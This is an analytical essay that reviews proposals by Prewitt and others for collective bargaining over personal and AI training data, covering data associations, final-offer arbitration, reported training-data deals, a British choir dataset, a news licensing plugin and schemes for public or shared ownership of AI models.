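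The brief proposes three rights. The right of digital association would let people and small organisations form and join associations. They could belong to several at once, but generally with only one set of terms for each product. The right to collective informational bargaining would let a certified association make a company negotiate. The right to fair representation would let members sue an association that is careless or disloyal, or that hides important information from them.

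An association first needs a charter from a regulator, such as the US Federal Trade Commission. It must then show, and periodically show again, that it represents enough people affected by a particular product. The brief suggests several thresholds, including 25,000 members who use the product, or members who together bring the company $1 million a year. The second threshold is easy to reach on a large platform. Facebook earned more than $200 per user in the United States and Canada in 2023, so fewer than 5,000 users there would be enough.

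The company must then bargain in good faith, which means meeting the association at reasonable times, supplying relevant information and leaving the disputed terms unchanged during the talks. If the talks fail, each side submits a final offer and neutral arbitrators choose one. Suppose the arbitrators think $5 a year per member is fair, and the company offers $3. The association will probably lose if it asks for $10 but win if it asks for $6, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. This works less well when offers combine payments with rules about children's data and AI training, because the arbitrators might prefer some terms from each.

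Arbitration would largely replace the strike. A company couldn't charge people more or give them worse service for joining an association, so a member would no longer expect to lose Slack during a dispute. But a company could still withdraw a service from everyone. When Canada passed a law to make large platforms bargain with news publishers, Meta responded in 2023 by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there.

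A platform with 250 million American users could in theory face 10,000 associations of 25,000 members each. The company, or a majority of the associations, could therefore ask for joint talks. The regulator would limit the number of bargaining groups, and the associations would sort themselves into those groups. If too many failed to join one, the regulator would put all the associations into a single group, where the large, medium or small associations could each block a deal by a two-thirds vote. This system protects minorities but puts several layers of representatives between a member and the company.

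### Who gets the protection, and who pays for it

The biggest improvement on the 2020 design is protection for people outside the association. If an association wins a privacy rule that the company could apply to everyone, such as a ban on selling certain data to brokers, the company must apply it to all similar users by default. Users may opt out, but the company can't pay them to do so. A firm could then no longer buy Ana's data first and get Ben's cheaply. The drugstore could also apply a rule to all passers-by without identifying anyone.

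If two associations still clash, one could sue the other for giving permissions that unreasonably harm its members. Freedman's second neighbour would then have a remedy, but a court or arbitrator would have to decide what was unreasonable, which is close to the judgement Prewitt thought too difficult for regulators.

Under the default rule, an association with 25,000 members could help set the terms for 250 million people who never voted for it, and it would struggle to get those people to pay. In 2021 Prewitt compared bans on delegating data rights to American "right to work" laws, which he sees as a device for weakening unions. Those laws let workers benefit from a union's contract without paying dues, and under the brief's proposal internet users could benefit from an association's work in much the same way. Payments for creative work could go to members alone, so an association of authors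 could fund itself from a share of royalties, while one that fought for privacy might need donations. The proposal may therefore favour associations that sell data over those that protect it.

Money also makes capture more likely. In 2020 Erichsen and Prewitt conceded that bargaining bodies could become corrupt and would need close monitoring. Cochrane and colleagues would require associations to be non-profit or non-stock corporations owned by their members, and would forbid companies to control them or steer users towards a particular one. But they would also let associations collect fees from the companies, perhaps at rates fixed by law, and suggest that a lasting equity stake in an AI company could keep an association solvent. Such a stake would give the association a reason to bargain less forcefully with that company.

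The government could also capture associations. Under the brief's proposal, the regulator would judge whether an association serves the public interest, using factors like those the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applies to broadcasters. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman invoked broadcasters' public-interest duties when he threatened them over a comedian's remarks. An administration could put similar pressure on an association of its critics.

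Joining would take less effort than in Prewitt's 2021 design. A company could show users a randomly ordered list of associations, or software could match each user with one based on their stated values. More people would probably join, but many of them might never vote.

### An appeal to families and churches

The 2021 essay presented coalitions as a way to restore power to citizens. The brief makes a conservative case for similar coalitions. Cochrane and colleagues blame the data economy for weakening marriage and family life, and draw on the sociologist Robert Nisbet and on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger institutions should leave decisions to smaller ones where possible. They imagine a religious association asking for AI tools that reflect its moral teaching, and a family association stopping companies from using members' conversations to train artificial romantic partners.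 According to an endnote, not every author endorses every argument, so Prewitt may not agree with all of them.

It is a sensible political move, since an idea that began among economists and technologists needs support in Congress and conservative states. It also affects the design. Under the 2021 proposal, individuals would join coalitions that the law required to be "fully member-controlled". The brief still lets individuals join, but treats communities as the normal unit, so a household or a church can be a member. It describes associations as "communities of communities".

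Churches and private schools don't always let their members vote. Cochrane and colleagues suggest that some of these institutions could still count as representing their members, partly because leaving is usually easy. That may be true for adults, but hardly for a teenager whose parents chose both the church and the school. The brief also doesn't settle who decides for a household whose members disagree.

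## Bargaining over AI training data and sharing ownership of AI

In January 2025, Prewitt turned from data in general to AI and asked what could stop its owners from gaining too much power. He expects AI to make people more interchangeable at work rather than replace them, which would still weaken their bargaining position. He compares this to early industrialisation, when by his account living standards fell for decades. Economic historians still disagree about whether they fell or stagnated.

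Prewitt sees three ways power spread out again after earlier inventions. Personal computers became cheap enough for ordinary people to own. Eighteenth-century states restrained the owners of printing presses through speech controls and copyright. Industrial workers formed unions. For AI, the equivalents are open models that anyone can download, state regulation or ownership, and collective bargaining over data.

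### Open models and closed data

Prewitt doesn't think any of these would be enough alone. Open models raise safety concerns, and they could fall behind as general training data runs short and progress depends more on computing power. A state without a leading model has uncertain leverage over the foreign companies that own one. A state with a leading model faces a worse problem, because a company that owned the model could buy political control, and a government that owned it might stop answering to its citizens. On bargaining, Prewitt concedes that specialised data is "unlikely to be a critical ingredient" in the best general models. This is a major concession because he compares data groups to unions, and a union has little leverage over an employer who doesn't need its members.

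To get around this, he proposes that groups build AI as well as sell data. A group would keep a unique dataset closed and use it to train a cheaper or open model, which might then compete with the leading models in one field. In his example, a medium-sized country's public hospitals put all their medical records under an intermediary that answers to the citizens. The intermediary trains a medical model on the records and sells access to it abroad, and the citizens share the proceeds.

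The plan depends on open models staying fairly close to the best ones, and so far they have. Prewitt published it on the day DeepSeek released R1, an open model that nearly matched the best American reasoning models, and in late 2026 the top open models are still only months behind. But new open models will appear only as long as companies like DeepSeek choose to give them away.

The other half of the plan is weaker. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a model, BloombergGPT, on general text and its own huge archive of financial documents. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, a general model, did better on most of the financial tasks where they could compare the two. Hospital records may give a stronger advantage, since little like them exists on the open web, but a group's lead might last only until the next general model.

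Prewitt answers that intermediaries should collect data nobody has yet, such as minute-by-minute blood chemistry and recordings from brain implants. Professionals might accept this monitoring more readily if their own association controlled the results. The conclusion is uncomfortable because Prewitt started by objecting to a drugstore that logs passers-by, and a leak of brain recordings would be far worse.

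### If AI does the thinking

In *New Solidarity For An AI-Disrupted Economy*, Prewitt and Henderson (2024) condense their magazine essay "Post-Cognitive Income" into a policy proposal for a more extreme future. They write that within five or ten years, AI might do any well-defined mental task better and more cheaply than a person. They identify three ways people could still earn income: owning capital, selling the use of their name or likeness, and doing work that depends on a relationship, such as counselling.

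They doubt that a universal basic income would end poverty as thoroughly as its supporters hope, and would rather have workers share future gains and losses through insurance pools, mutual trusts and mutual credit. They also adapt Henry George's argument about land. Owners usually justify keeping an asset's gains by pointing to their skill in managing it. If software manages the asset instead, more of the gain comes from the surrounding community, which then has a better claim to the asset.

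Insurance works badly against a loss that hits everyone at once, though. Suppose 1,000 translators each pay $1,000 a year into a pool. If ten lose their jobs, each can receive $100,000, but if 500 do, each gets $2,000. The pool would have to include people who gain from AI, and they have little reason to join.

Employers increasingly want data from keystroke trackers and warehouse wearables. Prewitt and Henderson's more practical idea is for existing unions to make access to this data part of ordinary negotiations. Employers already have to bargain with these unions, and AI companies can't easily get the same data elsewhere.

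### The capital singularity

Vincent and colleagues supplied the economic theory in a June 2025 position paper. They argue from economics and history and present no new experiments.

They start from the problem that Prewitt later took up in *The Progress Paradox*. Competition drives the price of information towards the cost of making one more copy, which is almost nothing. They say that secrecy and the difficulty of working out what a document implies can keep information worth producing, as can patents, public funding and monopoly.

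AI removes much of the difficulty of getting reported facts without buying the publication. For example, a trade journal might spend $50,000 finding out which battery factories are behind schedule. Copyright protects the journal's wording but not the facts. Readers once had to buy the journal or spend hours piecing the story together, but a chatbot can now give them the facts in a sentence.

When everyone can extract the same insight, most of the profit goes to whoever has the money to act on it. If the news about the factories allows a 2% gain on the stock market, a fund with $1 billion makes $20 million and a reader with $1,000 makes $20. Vincent and colleagues think investors may find they do best by pooling their capital and handing control to a few people or AI agents who pursue only returns. At the extreme, a single actor could hold most of the economy's money and information, an outcome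 they call a "capital singularity".

They consider this a safety problem because a company that stopped to consider safety or public opinion would lose ground to one that didn't. They also point out that auditors need to test an AI system on information it has never seen, much as examiners need unseen questions. If a few merged companies held all the valuable private information, outsiders would have little left to test with.

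The early steps of this argument are fairly standard economics, but the last is much weaker. Vincent and colleagues claim that every combination of companies would be stronger than its parts, yet they admit that researchers haven't settled whether larger pools of capital earn better returns. A $1 billion bet moves the price against the fund that makes it, and big organisations are often slow. AI may change these disadvantages, but nobody has shown that it will.

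Cheap copying also hurts AI companies, because rivals can train on a leading model's answers. Vincent develops this point in a later essay, arguing that AI companies sell something much like the books and articles they train on. In his hypothetical example, a laboratory stands to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper imitation of its model. Rules that protected the model's answers would also require the laboratory to pay $3 billion for training data, leaving it $2 billion better off than it would be without the rules.

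This is the best reason for AI companies to support collective bargaining voluntarily, as Vincent and colleagues ask them to. They also ask regulators to declare that joint bargaining by information producers doesn't break antitrust law, and researchers to find better ways of measuring how much particular data improves a model. They want AI safety advocates to fund and campaign for the programme.

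They mention its main danger only in a footnote, where they warn that organised labour could form "labor cartels" that also harm markets. This danger deserves more attention, because if one body sets the price of a whole industry's data, a giant company can pay a price that a university probably can't. Elsewhere, Vincent and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to let everyone except the market leaders use some pooled data freely.

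### What AI companies pay for

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly known deals for AI training data. Only six mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data, and only one of those six has a publicly known amount, $2,500. The disclosed payments total $677 million, but 57 of the 73 deals disclose no amount. Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million by early 2024 and paid its volunteer contributors nothing.

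These figures support Prewitt's complaint that scattered people get little, but they also show that putting data in one place isn't enough. Reddit and News Corp already bargain over huge collections and keep the money. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) find that only 7 of 24 major deals pay the original creators. One exception is the French newspaper Le Monde, whose journalists get 25% because their union had leverage. French law also entitles journalists to a share of some payments for reuse of their work. The case is therefore good evidence for Prewitt's combination of organisation and law, although the union bargained with a newspaper rather than an AI company.

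In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, more than all the disclosed deals combined. That is about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. Prewitt, who used to bring such cases, would know that a class action like this covers everyone who doesn't opt out and so avoids the problem of recruiting members. But the settlement was for downloading pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, so the case gives authors little leverage over a company that buys its copies.

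Prewitt and Henderson hoped that a scarcity of data would provide that leverage. In November 2024 they cited forecasts that AI companies might run out of data to scrape before 2026, and predicted that AI-generated "synthetic" data would be of limited use. The research group Epoch AI had made such a forecast for high-quality text in 2022, but by June 2024 it had moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. In December 2024 Microsoft released Phi-4, a small model trained largely on synthetic text. It beat GPT-4o, which had generated much of that text, on difficult science and mathematics questions.

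Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding it for correct answers, further weakens data holders' bargaining position. DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, on mathematics and programming problems that a computer could mark, without human examples of reasoning. The model's score on a US school mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. Novelists couldn't have prevented this improvement by withholding new books, although DeepSeek had first trained the underlying model on nearly 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, mostly from existing text.

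AI companies still pay for data they can't generate. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that Mercor, which recruits experts to write specialised material for AI laboratories, had annual revenue of about $450 million. This supports Prewitt's view that the valuable data is yet to be made, but Mercor pays its experts by the hour and deals with the laboratories itself. Data holders probably have the most leverage in fields such as medicine and news, which keep producing useful facts that no model can generate.

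### Fifteen choirs and a news plugin

The best documented test of a trusted data intermediary involved recordings of 15 British choirs. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst made the recordings to train AI models for an exhibition at Serpentine. The gallery's technology team ran the experiment in governing the recordings, and Prewitt helped with the research.

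In a survey with more than 100 responses, only 4% of singers were uncomfortable with the artists training a model on their voices, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people doing so. More than 92% wanted credit for their choir, while only 34% wanted it for themselves. This suggests that people can think as a group about data, as Prewitt hopes. Yet only 37 of several hundred singers voted in an online poll on the licence terms. About 80% of those voters backed non-commercial sharing with credit to the choirs.

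Prewitt had thought in 2021 that coalitions couldn't start without legislation, but Serpentine used contracts to start one. It made one of its own companies the intermediary and drew up an agreement that pools the singers' rights as performers. Soloists, whose voices can identify them, could also authorise the intermediary to use their data protection rights for them. A team of curators, lawyers and an independent data steward ran the intermediary and consulted the singers, so it looks more like a trustee than a coalition governed by its members.

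The licence from Serpentine Arts Technologies (2025) allows artistic, educational, research and private use. Commercial users need permission, and anyone who publishes a model trained on the recordings must let others reuse the model non-commercially. But the licence doesn't restrict anything the law would allow without permission. If courts decide that companies may train on recordings they can lawfully obtain, the licence would give the choirs much less control.

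Demand was small at first. According to Serpentine Arts Technologies' *UK Choral AI Dataset*, the full set of 483 recordings takes up about 240 GB, but in May 2025 only a 5.8 GB preview was available, and it had 21 downloads in a month. The documentation lists no commercial sales.

The news pilot tries what RadicalxChange calls sectoral data bargaining, in which producers across an industry negotiate through a common representative. RadicalxChange's *Federated Data Bargaining with OpenMined* (2025) describes a plugin for the website software WordPress. With it, a news outlet can let a trade association, or even RadicalxChange, control which AI systems can look up its articles to answer questions. RadicalxChange's *EU Data Union Strategy* recommends charging for each use instead of selling the articles in bulk.

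Charging for lookups is sensible because a model trained on last year's articles still needs today's. But several outlets usually report the same event. Suppose an AI company would pay $1 million for election results and any one of ten outlets could supply them. The outlets would bid the price down to almost nothing if they competed. By bargaining together, they could ask for nearly $1 million, unless one stayed out and sold the results for $50,000. The scheme therefore needs almost every outlet to join, which would make it a cartel.

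In MyData's *Saving Journalism with Sectoral Data Bargaining* (2025), Lakoubay, Henderson and Prewitt explain the prototype but don't name the outlets or give prices, revenue or results. In its other accounts, RadicalxChange counts many Indonesian outlets but doesn't report a contract with an AI company either.

WAN-IFRA's *We don’t want to sleepwalk into this* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph and Sky News have also formed a coalition to set standards for AI companies' use of journalism. These are relatively strong sellers. A small publisher quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Could an Alliance of News Organizations Build an LLM for Journalism* complains that the New York Times can strike deals while he has "no bargaining power". Sitra, a Finnish public fund, is running a licensing trial until the end of 2026 to find out which articles AI developers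 want and how they value them. The results should test demand better than anything RadicalxChange has published.

### Shares for the people who supply the data

RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) goes beyond licence fees to the question of who should own AI. It isn't clear whether Prewitt wrote any of it. The foundation thanks Weyl and the participants in a salon, probably Erichsen, Prewitt and Henderson's *AI's Grand Bargain* (2026), held in June.

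The essay begins with an internal Anthropic memo from 2021 that became public in the *Bartz* case. Its unknown author proposed giving people who supply training data a share of the profits, as if they held equity in the model. No company has done so, and RadicalxChange thinks none can afford to while its competitors train on the same material for free.

RadicalxChange therefore wants an antitrust safe harbor, an exemption that would let many small rights holders negotiate jointly with large AI developers without being treated as a cartel. If talks stalled, arbitrators would impose terms. American law already allows some joint licensing. The music societies ASCAP and BMI each license millions of songs collectively, but antitrust settlements have long required them to let members also make their own deals. A safe harbor could go further and let a group withhold its members' work.

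RadicalxChange says this would avoid the dispute over whether training is fair use. That seems too hopeful, because an arbitrator has to consider what each side would do without a deal. If a company may legally train on a published book without permission, that permission isn't worth much.

The safe harbor has some political support. RadicalxChange notes that the Trump administration, in its legislative framework for AI, urges Congress to let rights holders negotiate jointly. A similar bill for news publishers passed a Senate committee in 2022 and 2023, but the full Senate had not voted on it when the essay appeared.

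RadicalxChange bases its method for dividing the shares on a paper by Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the amount of training data, would determine how much all the data is worth. The data mixture, the proportion from each kind of source, would determine how to divide that sum. If data earned a $200 million share of a model's profits and books made up 30% of the mixture, authors would share $60 million.

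Scaling laws also show why it matters whether people bargain together. In a version that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, the part of a model's error that more data can remove is proportional to $D^{-0.28}$, where $D$ is the amount of data. If ten groups each hold a tenth of the data and one withdraws, that part of the error rises by about 3%. If nine withdraw, it rises by about 90%, far more than nine times 3%. A company that deals with the groups one at a time can therefore truthfully tell each of them that its data hardly matters.

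The mixture is a less reliable guide because the company chooses it and could replace some of the books with synthetic text derived from them. The authors' share would then shrink even though the model still depended on their work.

### Public shares and a price on every model

RadicalxChange also wants the public to own part of AI, because society bears AI's risks. In *AI is a Public Resource*, Sanders (2026) promised in June to introduce a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. RadicalxChange says he has since introduced it. The foundation prefers a fund to giving shares to individuals, because well-connected buyers in 1990s Russia quickly acquired the shares the state had given citizens.

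Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that a government that depends on AI companies' share prices may become reluctant to restrain them, and cites Norway's oil investments as a precedent. RadicalxChange acknowledges the same worry. A public fund might try to avoid this problem by taking cash or non-voting shares, but it would still lose money whenever a regulation hurt profits.

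The foundation's more original suggestion is to apply partial common ownership to powerful models, perhaps with the government as the only buyer that could make a laboratory sell at its stated price. RadicalxChange argues that one buyer is enough to make owners state accurate prices. It cites Taiwan, which used a similar rule for land from 1954 to 1977, but gives no figures on how accurate the owners' prices were. The threat of a purchase has to be credible, because a laboratory that thinks one unlikely gains by naming too low a price, as the gallery with the painting would. If a laboratory named a price of perhaps $100 billion, the government would need that much money available to make the threat credible.

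Unlike land, models are also easy to copy. A laboratory that sold a model could keep a copy unless the law forbade it, and would still employ the people who knew how to build the next one.

RadicalxChange instead proposes that a public trust own the model and license it to approved operators, who could take the licence from one another by paying the stated price. It admits that the highest bidder may be the company best at extracting money from users, so voters or their representatives would first have to decide which uses to allow. Prewitt wanted groups to bargain over data partly because he doubted that regulators could make that kind of decision.
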